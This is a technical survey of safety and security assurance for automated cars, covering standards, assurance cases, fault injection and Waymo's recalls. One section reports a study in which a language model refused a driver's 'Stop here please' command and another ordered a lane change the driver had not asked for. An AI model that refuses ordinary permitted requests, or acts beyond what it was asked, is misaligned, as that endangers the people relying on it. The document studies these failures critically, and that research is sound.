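They also suggest running the same image several times and comparing the results. As with accidental faults, this can miss lasting damage unless the repeat runs use a second accelerator.

The attack is less practical than one over a data link. It required removing the device's casing and positioning the coil precisely, and somebody with that much access to a car could also cut a brake line. The percentages do not apply to a car's computer, because the device tested is not a car part. The results are still useful for studying accidental faults, because electromagnetic pulses and particle strikes can have similar effects on a chip.

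### Secure boot and signed models

With secure boot, a control unit checks a digital signature on its software each time it starts, and does not run altered software. Ranjbar and colleagues recommend signing neural networks in the same way. This matters because a small change to the weights can be enough to endanger the vehicle, as with the two flipped bits in OpenPilot.

A signature proves that the file came from the manufacturer and has not changed since, but not that the network is safe. If an attacker has planted misleading examples in the training data, the manufacturer will sign the resulting network like any other. An attacker may also exploit a weakness in genuine software after it has started. Manufacturers therefore have to combine signatures with control over the training data and checks while the car drives.

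Designers must also decide what the car should do when a software signature is invalid. If the car is parked, it can stay parked. If the braking computer restarts on the motorway and finds an invalid signature, it must not run the altered program, but the car still needs brakes. A second braking channel with separately protected software solves this problem, provided that the same attack cannot alter both channels.

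### Where safety and security conflict

An attacker can exploit many safety measures. If an alarm makes the car stop, anyone who can trigger the alarm can stop the car, and perhaps a whole fleet at once. Ignoring suspicious alarms would prevent this but also leave the car driving with real faults. A more limited response can help, such as slowing down and relying on another sensor until the car has checked the alarm against a second source.

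The most difficult conflict is over updates. Security engineers want to close a known weakness within days, before attackers use it, but safety engineers want to test the changed system first. Testing a retrained network can mean repeating the whole test programme, including the 30,000 simulated encounters with a child stepping out from behind a van.

The response to the Jeep attack suggests a way to reduce this conflict. The mobile network operator blocked the remote access, which protected the cars without changing their software, and Fiat Chrysler distributed the software fix separately. Manufacturers can also isolate the radio's software from the driving functions. If they can show that the radio cannot affect the brakes, they can fix its software quickly without retesting the brakes.

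### ISO/SAE 21434 and UN Regulation 155

ISO/SAE 21434 (2021), the international standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles, requires engineers to list what an attacker could damage, trace how an attack could reach it, and rate the attack's feasibility and its potential harm to safety, finances, the car's operation or privacy. Engineers then decide whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk. The standard covers the car's whole life, including the search for new weaknesses after release, but does not prescribe particular key sizes or detectors.

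A security risk rating differs from an ASIL because an attacker can choose the moment. For example, a malfunction might be able to kill someone (S3) and be impossible to control (C3), but only in a very rare driving situation (E1). The class numbers add up to 7, which gives ASIL A. An attacker could wait for that situation, so its rarity offers little protection. If engineers rated the exposure as E4 for this reason, the sum would be 10 and the hazard would be ASIL D. SEDAN's rule of basing key sizes on the ASIL therefore has a weakness, because a function with a low ASIL may still need strong protection against attacks.

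UN Regulation 155 is binding in the countries that apply it. In the European Union, it has covered new vehicle types since July 2022 and all new vehicles since July 2024. A manufacturer must have a certified system for managing cybersecurity, and the certificate lasts at most three years. The manufacturer must also show that it has assessed and reduced the risks to each vehicle type, monitor its vehicles for attacks, and report to the authority at least once a year. Many manufacturers use ISO/SAE 21434, a voluntary standard, to show that they meet these requirements.

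A companion rule, UN Regulation 156, covers software updates. Before releasing an update, the manufacturer must assess whether it affects safety or any function that the authorities have approved. If it changes an approved function, the manufacturer may need a new or extended approval first. The manufacturer can therefore usually release a fix for the radio sooner than a retrained perception network.

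Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to deal with weaknesses "within a reasonable timeframe" but sets no number of days. If a perception network has a known weakness and its replacement is still being tested, the manufacturer has to decide whether the cars may keep driving. It can restrict automated driving to roads or speeds where the weakness is not dangerous, or switch the function off until the tests are complete.

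## What makes a safety argument for such a vehicle acceptable?

Fault injection, timing measurements, proofs and attack analyses each cover one part of a car, so none of them alone shows that the whole car is safe. Engineers combine them in an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or secure in a stated use. Many engineers use the term "safety case" for an assurance case that deals only with safety.

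The standards describe what a safety argument must cover but largely leave engineers and assessors to judge how much evidence is enough. That judgement depends on whether each step of the argument follows logically, whether the evidence fits the conditions on the road, and how hard anyone has tried to prove the argument wrong.

### Five standards and where they stop

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions but not nominal performance. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, a draft for the next edition, keeps this limit.

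ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), deals with functional insufficiencies. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) summarises its process. Engineers look for conditions that could trigger a hazard, such as low sun, and test the hazardous scenarios they know about. They then search for unknown ones and change the function if the remaining risk is too high.

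*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) lists four principles that can define "too high": the car must be at least as safe as what it replaces, its benefits must outweigh its new risks, its risk must be as low as reasonably practicable, or it must not noticeably raise the death rate of the age group least likely to die. A car can satisfy one of these and fail another. For example, the benefits of a car that prevents ten deaths and causes one outweigh its new risks, but its risk is not as low as reasonably practicable if a cheap extra sensor would have prevented that one death.

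ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends both standards to learned components but leaves the hazard analysis to those standards. It is a Publicly Available Specification, which ISO can publish faster than a full standard. It mainly gives principles for building a safety argument for each project, because ISO considered the technology too varied and fast-moving for detailed requirements.

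The remaining two documents cover whole automated vehicles, which engineers sort into levels. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. At level 3, it drives itself but may signal the driver to take over, and at level 4 it needs no driver within its operational design domain. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), or ISO/TS 5083, gives guidance for levels 3 and 4. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), or UL 4600, covers safety cases for vehicles that drive without human supervision. UL calls its requirements "necessary, but possibly not sufficient".

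| Document | Subject | Main limits | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262:2018 | Malfunctions | No nominal performance | Draft of Part 8 out for a vote |
| ISO 21448:2022 | Functional insufficiencies, foreseeable misuse | No attacks or deliberate abuse | Working draft of the next edition |
| ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | Errors of AI elements | No hazard analysis, few detailed requirements | Due for revision |
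| ISO/TS 5083:2025 | Automated driving, levels 3 and 4 | Exempts systems already in use or development when it appeared | Due for revision |
| UL 4600, third edition, 2023 | Safety cases for unsupervised driving | No driver supervision, few details on security | Current |

The vote on Part 8 of ISO 26262 opened on 14 October 2026 and lasts 12 weeks. A week earlier, ISO registered two parts of a full standard on AI safety in vehicles, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*. Part 1 will define the terms, and Part 2 will contain general requirements. ISO plans later parts for particular methods such as machine learning. A safety argument that follows today's editions may need changes within a few years.

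### A dangerous component without an ASIL

Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm show why one standard is not enough. Their example is a level 2 function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. A learned component checks whether the car is on a motorway. If it misclassifies a nearby road as a motorway, the function becomes available where it does not work properly.

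Under ISO 26262, the hazard is rated S2, E2 and C2, which is too low for an ASIL, on the grounds that the driver is responsible for using the function in the right place. ISO 21448 does not let engineers dismiss a hazard because the situation is rare, so with the same severity and controllability ratings, the hazard needs a further risk assessment.

The ISO 21448 result is more convincing because a driver who sees that the function is available has little reason to doubt that it works there. Abbaspour and colleagues conclude that a learned component can need the full ISO/PAS 8800 process even if it has no ASIL.

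### The ISO/PAS 8800 lifecycle

The process begins with an outline of the assurance argument, which engineers fill in as they work:

1. They turn the vehicle's safety requirements into measurable requirements for the learned component.
2. They choose a type of network and protective measures, such as redundant sensors or a monitor.
3. They analyse how gaps or mistakes in the data could cause harm, then specify, collect, check and maintain the datasets. Each safety requirement has to be traceable to requirements on the data, and back.
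4. They test the component against its requirements, and then test whether it meets the safety goals when it is part of the vehicle.
5. They trace errors to their causes, which may lie in the data, the network or the requirements themselves, and correct them.
6. During operation, they collect data from the road, regularly re-evaluate the argument, and approve any retrained network again before release.

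They also need evidence that the software used for training works correctly, because a mistake there could affect every network it produces.

Abbaspour and colleagues apply the requirements step to the motorway check. The component must combine satellite positioning, cameras and radar. A position error of 5 metres must reduce its accuracy by less than 1%, and its accuracy must differ by at most 2% between cities, suburbs and the countryside. It must be right at least 99% of the time, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. It must also calculate a confidence score at least five times a second. If the score falls below 0.80, the car must alert the driver and begin to slow down within 100 milliseconds.

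They offer the list as a proof of concept, and it shows how hard this step is. One requirement sets an accuracy of 99% but also allows only one error in ten hours. At five classifications a second, there are 180,000 classifications in that time, so 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 errors. The 100-millisecond limit is also less strict than it looks, because up to 200 milliseconds can pass before the next score shows the problem. Another requirement makes the car slow to 10 km/h if its estimated position drifts by more than 3 metres in 30 seconds. Slowing that much on a motorway could cause a rear-end collision, so this safety measure needs its own hazard analysis.

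Meeting the component's requirements must also keep the vehicle's risk acceptable. Abbaspour and colleagues give an example target of at most one undesired event, such as a collision, per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, one false classification in ten hours is one per 1,000 kilometres. The car would therefore meet the target only if at most one in 1,000 false classifications led to such an event, and the example contains no evidence for that fraction. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) identifies this as a general gap, because ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that engineers have already divided the vehicle's risk target into error rates for its components, but the existing standards provide no such division for level 3 systems.

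### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the detector recognises pedestrians at dusk". Evidence is a result, such as a detection rate of 98% on 50,000 test images. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and without it even many test reports prove very little. In this example, the argument must show that enough of the images were taken at dusk and that they resemble the streets where the car will drive.

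Many engineers draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Boxes for claims, reasoning and evidence form a graph without loops, so no claim can support itself. According to *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022), a diamond marks any element not yet developed.

The wording of a safety claim can hide a gap in the argument. UL Standards & Engagement, which publishes UL 4600, reports an example that the safety researcher Philip Koopman used to explain the standard. In it, a car avoids pedestrians by manoeuvring around the ones it has detected, and stops if it cannot. Both actions depend on detection, so the argument also needs a claim about pedestrians the car might fail to detect.

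### An assurance case for pedestrian detection

An invented safety argument shows how evidence from several layers fits together. Its main claim is that in daylight on dry city streets, at up to 50 km/h, the car will almost never hit a pedestrian who is standing in its path and visible from 25 metres away.

At this speed the car travels 13.9 metres a second, and with a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared it needs 13.8 metres to stop. If the brakes respond 0.3 seconds after the camera captures a frame, the car travels another 4.2 metres in that time. This leaves 7 metres, or half a second, to detect the pedestrian, which is five frames at ten frames a second. The engineers reserve one frame for repeating a calculation after a hardware error and four for the network.

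| Layer | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | A hardware error costs at most one frame, except for dangerous undetected errors at a rate of 0.4 FIT | Beam tests, fault injection into the protected computer |
| System software | The brakes respond within 0.3 seconds of the frame | Timing measurements |
| Network | It detects the pedestrian in at least one of four frames, in all but one in 10,000 encounters | 30,000 varied simulated encounters without a failure |
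| Whole vehicle | Once the network has detected the pedestrian, the car stops in time | Reachable sets, braking tests on a track |

The distance calculation connects the four claims and shows what each team has to deliver. The network does not have to recognise the pedestrian in every frame, nor does the hardware have to correct an error immediately.

Each piece of evidence is valid only under certain conditions. The simulated encounters must resemble real ones, the injected faults must resemble those that occur in the chip, and the road must be as dry as the test track. A complete safety case would need further claims about each of these conditions, and about attacks, moving pedestrians and the operational design domain.

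### One false latency limit

Suppose the engineers measured the 0.3-second delay on a cool test bench with few objects in view. In a crowded street on a hot day, the delay rises to 0.7 seconds. The car then travels 9.7 metres before the brakes respond, leaving only 1.5 metres for detection, which is enough for one frame.

This error affects every layer:

- The network must now detect the pedestrian in the very first frame. If it misses 1% of pedestrians in that frame, the car may fail in one encounter in 100 instead of one in 10,000. The 30,000 simulated encounters say nothing about this, because they counted only failures in four frames.
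- The hardware no longer has time to repeat a calculation. An error that it detects and corrects can now lead to a collision, so the figure of 0.4 FIT is too low.
- The reachable sets are still correct for a delay of 0.3 seconds, but they no longer describe the car.

If the network finds the pedestrian only in the second frame, the car can hit them at about 15 km/h. The track tests would not have revealed the problem, because a single dummy on an empty track gives the computer little to process.

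Four pieces of evidence that seemed separate all depended on one assumption. An assurance case helps only if it states this assumption once and links it to every claim that needs it. Engineers can then see what else to recheck when a measurement changes, and can repair the argument at a different layer from the one that failed. For example, with a delay of 0.7 seconds, a speed limit of 43 km/h in crowded streets would restore all five frames.

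### The battery-charge estimator

*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) applies ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 together to a much simpler function, in which a neural network estimates how full an electric car's battery is. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery. The battery can then overheat and, in the most severe case, release gas into the passenger compartment.

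The researchers, from the Swedish institute RISE, divided the work between the network and a conventional monitor, which checks voltage and temperature and can block a dangerous estimate. ISO 26262 applies to the complete function, the monitor and the other conventional parts, while ISO/PAS 8800 applies to the network and the system around it. They did not need ISO 21448 because the function does not use complex sensors such as cameras.

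This split gives the strictest requirements to the part that engineers can check most easily. But if the monitor can't catch every dangerous failure of the network, the network keeps some of the safety requirements. Skoglund and colleagues went through the sensor failures listed in ISO 26262 and assigned each protective measure to the monitor or the network. For the network, they still needed evidence about values that get stuck, shift, oscillate or leave their valid range.

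They then tested how the network reacts to faulty inputs. The network receives voltage, current and temperature, each scaled to between 0 and 1 and stored as a 64-bit number, and uses 300 past readings for each estimate. In each experiment, they fixed one bit of one input at 0 or 1 throughout a complete discharge of the battery. They did this for 62 of the 64 bits and compared the estimates with those from the correct data.

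Faults in the voltage input caused the largest errors, followed by current and temperature. Nearly all the damage came from faults in the exponent bits. The effect also depended on the charge level, with one voltage fault causing large errors only below about 44%. Holding a bit at 0 distorted the temperature data more than the other inputs but changed the network's estimates least, so engineers could not have predicted the effect on the estimates from the size of the input error alone.

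A simple range check would catch some of these faults but miss others. If the second-lowest exponent bit is stuck at 1, a voltage value of 0.4 becomes 1.6, which the check would reject, but 0.2 becomes 0.8, which is a permitted value. A high exponent bit stuck at 0 shrinks an input almost to zero, which also passes the check.

The experiments show that the network needs protection, but not that the proposed monitor provides it, because testing the monitor was left to future work. The experiments also measured only the size of the errors, not their direction, although the most severe hazard arises only when the estimate is too low. The data came from discharging at room temperature, while overcharging happens during charging. In a GSN diagram of this case, the claim that the monitor prevents overcharging would still carry the diamond that marks a claim as undeveloped.

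### Language models that take driving commands

In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) tried to build a safety argument for a language model that controls a car, but could not complete it. The researchers, from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, examined Talk2Drive, an open-source system that transcribes a driver's spoken command and has a language model choose a program to carry it out.

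The argument starts from the hazard of delayed steering and considers two possible causes, a slow answer and poor value alignment. ISO/PAS 8800 defines value alignment as behaviour that matches human values and people's expectations of the system. It suggests five methods: adversarial testing, an ethical framework, written instructions about values, training with a reward model, and robustness tests.

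Carmakers can fully use only some of these methods because they usually buy a finished model. They do not control its training data and often cannot retrain it. They can give it written instructions, but they then depend on the model to apply them correctly. Feakins and colleagues call this approach untested in safety-critical use.

They spoke 30 commands to the system with each of four models:

| Model | Average delay | Longest delay | Same action as a simple keyword rule |
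|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 s (model only) | 105 s | 63% |

At 30 metres per second, a car travels 55 metres during even the shortest average delay. The percentages do not measure correctness, because the keyword rule itself gave odd results, such as a lane change when the driver said "Please speed up".

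Individual failures are more informative. When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo answered that it could not assist with the request. In another run, the driver asked the car to slow down and move to the right lane. The speech recogniser produced no text, and Claude Opus 4.5 ordered a change to the left lane.

Thirty commands are far too few to estimate how often this happens, as the researchers acknowledge, but one refusal is enough to disprove a claim that the car always stops on request. Their conclusion that models which reason before answering are entirely unsuitable for cars is too strong, because it rests mainly on one model in one configuration, and all four models have successors. The conclusion also does not apply to designs that keep the language model out of the fast control loop.

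A simple remedy for the refusal is to handle the stop command with conventional software, since the keyword rule recognised that request, and to use the model only for requests that can wait. An assessor could then accept a safety argument for the stop command without knowing how the model was trained. The argument for the other commands the model may give would remain incomplete.

### AMLAS, SACE and Assurance 2.0

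Standards give little guidance on writing the argument itself, and several methods are meant to help. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), from the University of York, applies to a single learned component. Its six stages cover scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and integration into the vehicle. Together they produce 34 documents or other pieces of evidence, which engineers insert into ready-made GSN patterns.

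Borg and colleagues tested AMLAS independently of its developers. They built SMIRK, an open-source pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a simulator, and published the complete safety case for its detector. The case was large even though they deliberately kept the operational design domain narrow. They also found that choosing among trained networks involves a safety decision, because the formula that ranks the candidates determines how many false alarms are worth accepting for one fewer missed pedestrian. The whole team therefore has to agree on the formula.

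SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments), also from York, covers the whole system. It starts with the environment and hazardous scenarios, and also deals with what happens when the vehicle leaves its intended conditions. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) describes how York's methods build the argument gradually from the results of each activity. In the pedestrian case, AMLAS would mainly produce the claim about the network, while SACE would provide the claims about speed, braking and crowded streets. The 0.3-second limit affects both, so the teams have to share it.

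Assurance 2.0, by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, concentrates on the quality of the reasoning. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) describes its main elements. Every step in the argument must be one of five kinds: making a claim more specific, replacing it with an equivalent one, dividing it into parts, calculating, or adding evidence. A *side claim* justifies the step, for example by stating that the parts cover the whole. A *defeater* is a reason why the argument might be wrong. Engineers must refute each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk. In the pedestrian case, one defeater would be "the delay may exceed 0.3 seconds in a crowded street".

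These methods work well together because AMLAS and SACE help engineers decide what evidence to collect, while Assurance 2.0 helps them check whether it supports the claims. Chen and colleagues consider AMLAS labour-intensive and too focused on development, and criticise Assurance 2.0 for offering no standard way to find all the necessary claims. They propose dividing the work into three phases (requirements, testing and after release) and checking six factors in each: people, machines, methods, materials, measurements and the environment. Such a checklist makes engineers less likely to forget a whole subject, but it cannot show that the claims within each subject are complete.

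### Should confidence be a number?

Some researchers want to calculate how strongly an assessor should believe the main claim. Supporters can argue that numbers make disagreements visible and show which doubts matter most. Critics worry that the calculation takes too much work and makes guesses look precise.

Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, examined the amount of work. They were responding to Graydon and Holloway, who had found no empirical evidence in 2017 that such methods could handle large arguments. They compared three methods:

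- Bayesian networks use a probability for each piece of evidence and weights for how strongly each claim supports the next.
- Dempster–Shafer theory asks for two ratings of each piece of evidence, one for whether it is acceptable and one for how sure the assessor is.
- Certus, which Diemert and Weber developed themselves, uses nine levels of belief in words, from "reject" to "certain", and rules for combining them.

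The modelled argument has 226 claims and 132 pieces of evidence, which makes it about as large as published ones. In the worst case, the assessor makes every decision by hand, while in the average case, software supplies standard settings for four out of five steps.

| Method | Decisions, worst case | Decisions, average case | Hours, average case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 971 | 480 | 14 |
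| Dempster–Shafer | 1,716 | 735 | 26 |
| Certus | 10,141 | 390 | 13 |

Diemert and Weber assumed, without timing anyone, that each decision about evidence takes five minutes and every other decision takes 30 seconds. These assumptions largely determine the result, since 11 of the 13 hours for Certus go to rating evidence. Dempster–Shafer takes twice as long mainly because its second rating counts as another five minutes. If an assessor who had just read the evidence needed only one minute for that rating, its total would fall from 26 to about 17 hours. The estimate that one step in five needs special treatment also comes from work on Certus.

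Even 26 hours is little compared with the work of testing a car, so effort alone is a weak reason to reject these methods. A stronger objection is that the result may not mean anything. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure of each of the four claims in the pedestrian case. The probability that all four are true is 66% if the doubts are independent, but 90% if they all come from the same latency limit.

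When parts of the argument are redundant, a shared assumption makes the calculated total too high instead, just as common causes do for redundant channels. An assessor can include such links in the calculation only if they know about them. The numbers therefore help assessors compare doubts and decide what to test next, but a high total is not a good reason to release a car.

A measured number, such as a failure rate from 30,000 encounters, has a clear meaning as long as the conditions it was measured under still apply. ISO/PAS 8800 has a section on the role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments. An assessor needs both targets and arguments, because no measurement can show that the engineers thought of every hazard.

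### Do assurance cases invite confirmation bias?

An assurance case starts from the conclusion that the car is safe, and the people who write it usually want to sell the car. They may look for evidence that supports the conclusion and stop when they have enough. Chen and colleagues add that engineers sometimes draw the GSN diagram to document decisions they have already made. A neat diagram can then make a weak argument look thorough.

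Defenders of assurance cases reply that if a manufacturer hands over only test reports, its assumptions are just as biased but harder to find. The latency limit in the pedestrian example could be wrong with or without an assurance case, but an assessor can question it only if someone has written it down. Starting the argument before the design is finished also helps, because engineers can then still change the design to fix any gaps they find.

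Defeaters are a more direct remedy, because engineers have to argue against their own case to write them. Diemert and Weber list six published cases, including one for the machine that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. The cases average 144 claims and 99 defeaters, so engineers can use the method on large systems. The sample is not independent, because Diemert or Diemert's employer was involved in at least five of the six. The number of defeaters also doesn't measure their quality. A team may write down only the objections it can answer, and Chen and colleagues still list confirmation bias among the unsolved problems of Assurance 2.0.

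Outside reviewers can find objections that the team has missed. UL 4600 requires both self-assessment and independent assessment, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). Independence helps most if the reviewers can run their own tests. Reviewers who only read the pedestrian case will find a measured delay of 0.3 seconds and a correct calculation, but they would have a good chance of finding the 0.7-second delay if they could heat the computer and fill the camera's view with people.

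## Does the assurance still hold after release?

An assurance case applies to the cars, software and roads that engineers examined, and all three change once the cars are in service. Manufacturers therefore have to keep collecting evidence, correct the faults they find and check that the corrections work. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has found defects this way and corrected some within weeks. But its cars have continued to pass stopped school buses and enter closed freeway lanes after updates meant to prevent this.

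### What changes on the road

After release, road crews close lanes and put up new signs, and a growing fleet meets rare situations more often. In October 2025, Waymo's cars drove about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). At that rate, a situation that arises once in ten million miles comes up about every five weeks.

Companies also extend the operational design domain. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved a wider domain for Waymo on 21 November 2025, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*. Waymo began offering freeway rides the same month, according to TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. Miles driven on city streets provide little evidence of how a car will handle a closed freeway lane.

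The car itself also changes after release. If a camera turns by half a degree on its mount, an object 50 metres away appears 44 centimetres to one side of its true position, which may put a pedestrian on the wrong side of the kerb. Comparing the camera with the lidar can reveal this, unless both have shifted together. A fault rate measured on new chips may also be too low for older ones.

A software update can change the behaviour of every car in a fleet within days, so a mistake in the update affects the whole fleet, whereas a worn camera affects only one car.

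### Which evidence survives retraining?

A retrained network of the same size usually performs the same calculations with different weights. Some of the evidence about the old network therefore still applies:

| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Raw fault rate of the chip | Still valid |
| Share of hardware errors that change the output | Measure again, because the weights affect which errors matter |
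| Running time | Usually valid for the network, but later steps may take longer if it reports more objects |
| Proofs about the network's outputs | Run the verification tool again |
| Conformal error bounds | Calibrate again |
| Reachable sets of the vehicle | Valid if the new network stays within the assumed error bound |
| Failure-free encounters and miles | Strictly speaking, the count restarts |
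| Monitor limits for the network's internal values | Set them again |

Reachable sets depend on an error limit rather than on a particular network, so they remain valid for a new network if the perception team shows that it stays within that limit. Nobody then has to repeat the braking analysis.

Engineers can't always divide the work this way. A planner may work well only because of how the old network behaves, so replacing that network with a more accurate one can make the car drive worse.

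### Regression tests and staged release

A regression test runs the old and new software on the same stored scenarios to find anything that has become worse. The total number of failures can fall even if the new version fails in scenarios that the old one handled correctly. Suppose the old version fails in 500 of 100,000 scenarios and the new one in 300. The new version may have corrected 400 failures and introduced 200, and engineers need to examine those 200 before release. They also have to add new scenarios, because the stored ones contain only situations that somebody has thought of or recorded.

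In a staged release, the manufacturer first updates a few cars and watches them before updating the rest. This limits the harm from common faults but often misses rare ones. NHTSA estimated Waymo's fleet at 2,000 cars in October 2025, and each drove about 1,000 miles a week. At that rate, 100 cars running a new version for two weeks would cover 200,000 miles. A fault that occurs on average once in a million miles would have only an 18% chance of appearing.

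Monitoring therefore has to continue after the last car receives the update. UL 4600 uses *safety performance indicators*, measurements tied to particular claims in the safety case. For the claim that a car stays stopped for a school bus, the indicator could be the number of times a car drives on too early. A single early start is then a reason to re-examine the claim, even if nobody was hurt.

An indicator that relies on the car's own perception misses violations caused by perception errors. If the car does not recognise that a bus has its lights flashing, its log will not record the violation. Engineers need an independent record, such as video from the bus, to detect these cases.

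### The school-bus recall

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around it while children were getting off. NHTSA learned of the incident from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. The agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had happened before.

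Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had a rule against blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The rule had caused no known problems until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the car predicted other road users' behavior. After that release, the software sometimes classified the car as blocking a stopped bus, and the car drove on to get out of the way.

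Tests of separate modules can easily miss this kind of fault. The prediction change may have been an improvement by itself, and the rule about priority vehicles makes sense for a bus that is trying to move. The danger came from combining them, so engineers would have needed a closed-loop test with a stopped school bus to find it.

Waymo's monitoring detected an early case on 22 September, and its engineers found the cause in October after noticing that such events had become more frequent. On 30 October the company decided to release a correction outside its normal schedule. It updated the cars in stages from 5 to 17 November, so the whole fleet had the correction eight weeks after the first known case. On 10 December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. In the US, a recall is also the legal procedure for reporting a safety defect and its remedy. No car had to go to a garage because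 Waymo had already installed the correction.

The recall report lists 12 traffic citations and no collisions between 25 September and 14 November. The fleet drove about 14 million miles in those seven weeks, or 1.2 million miles per citation. By the rule of three, Waymo would have needed about 36 million miles without a citation to show with 95% confidence that the correction had cut the citation rate to a tenth. That is 18 weeks of driving at the October pace, not counting school holidays.

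Waymo said it believed the software update made its cars better than human drivers in this situation, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents in November. Some may have involved cars still waiting for the update, but officials there pointed to at least three that happened after the rollout, according to The Washington Times (2025).

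NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US accident investigation agency, describes another incident that followed on 12 January 2026. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant in Michigan, who answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

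The correction to the priority rule could not have prevented this, because the immediate cause was a person's wrong answer. A recall remedy can therefore work as designed while the dangerous behaviour continues for another reason.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the agency's filing, in which "a majority" of the known incidents occurred after 17 November 2025. The total number of incidents is confidential. Waymo says its cars have received no citations for school bus violations since March.

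The published counts measure different things. Austin's schools documented 19 violations and Atlanta's six, while Waymo's 12 are citations connected with one software fault. None of the counts includes how often the cars stopped correctly for a bus, so nobody can use them to calculate a failure rate.

### Closed freeway lanes

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the freeway incidents began in April 2026, when Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken measures to improve how the cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

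Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and filed a recall for 3,871 vehicles on 17 June. In its report to NHTSA, Waymo attributes the defect to cars failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. Better perception would help if a car did not recognise the cones, but the planner would need to change if the car recognised them and drove between them to avoid something else. The report does not give the number of incidents with each cause.

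The remedy addressed both. Waymo improved how the cars recognize construction zones, gave those zones higher priority, and made the cars slow down when they detect that they may be in one. It also used information about planned closures to keep cars away from them. This method doesn't depend on the cameras, but it works only for closures that Waymo knows about. The company began updating the cars on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June and finished the updates by 29 June.

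The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites recall documents that list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. California's DMV said three cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 on 5 November, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026). *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes another incident, in which a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic.

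The California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November, citing an imminent hazard to public safety. The ban covers both commercial service and driverless testing (*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026). Waymo then stopped freeway driving everywhere, including in the five of its 13 operating areas where it had offered it (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

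On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over officers directing traffic by hand. The second recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had finished the update for that defect on 6 November.

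Driving restrictions also served as a temporary remedy in a flood-related recall. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo said its cars might slow down for a flooded lane on faster roads but not stop. NHTSA notes that Waymo tightened the cars' weather limits and updated their maps while it worked on a permanent remedy.

| Recall | Filed | Vehicles | Defect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
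| 25E084 | 10 Dec 2025 | 3,067 | Drives on before a school bus has finished loading or unloading | Update, 5–17 Nov 2025 |
| 26E026 | 6 May 2026 | 3,791 | May not stop for a flooded lane | Weather limits and new maps at first |
| 26E035 | 17 June 2026 | 3,871 | Enters freeway construction zones at speed | Update, 16–29 June 2026 |
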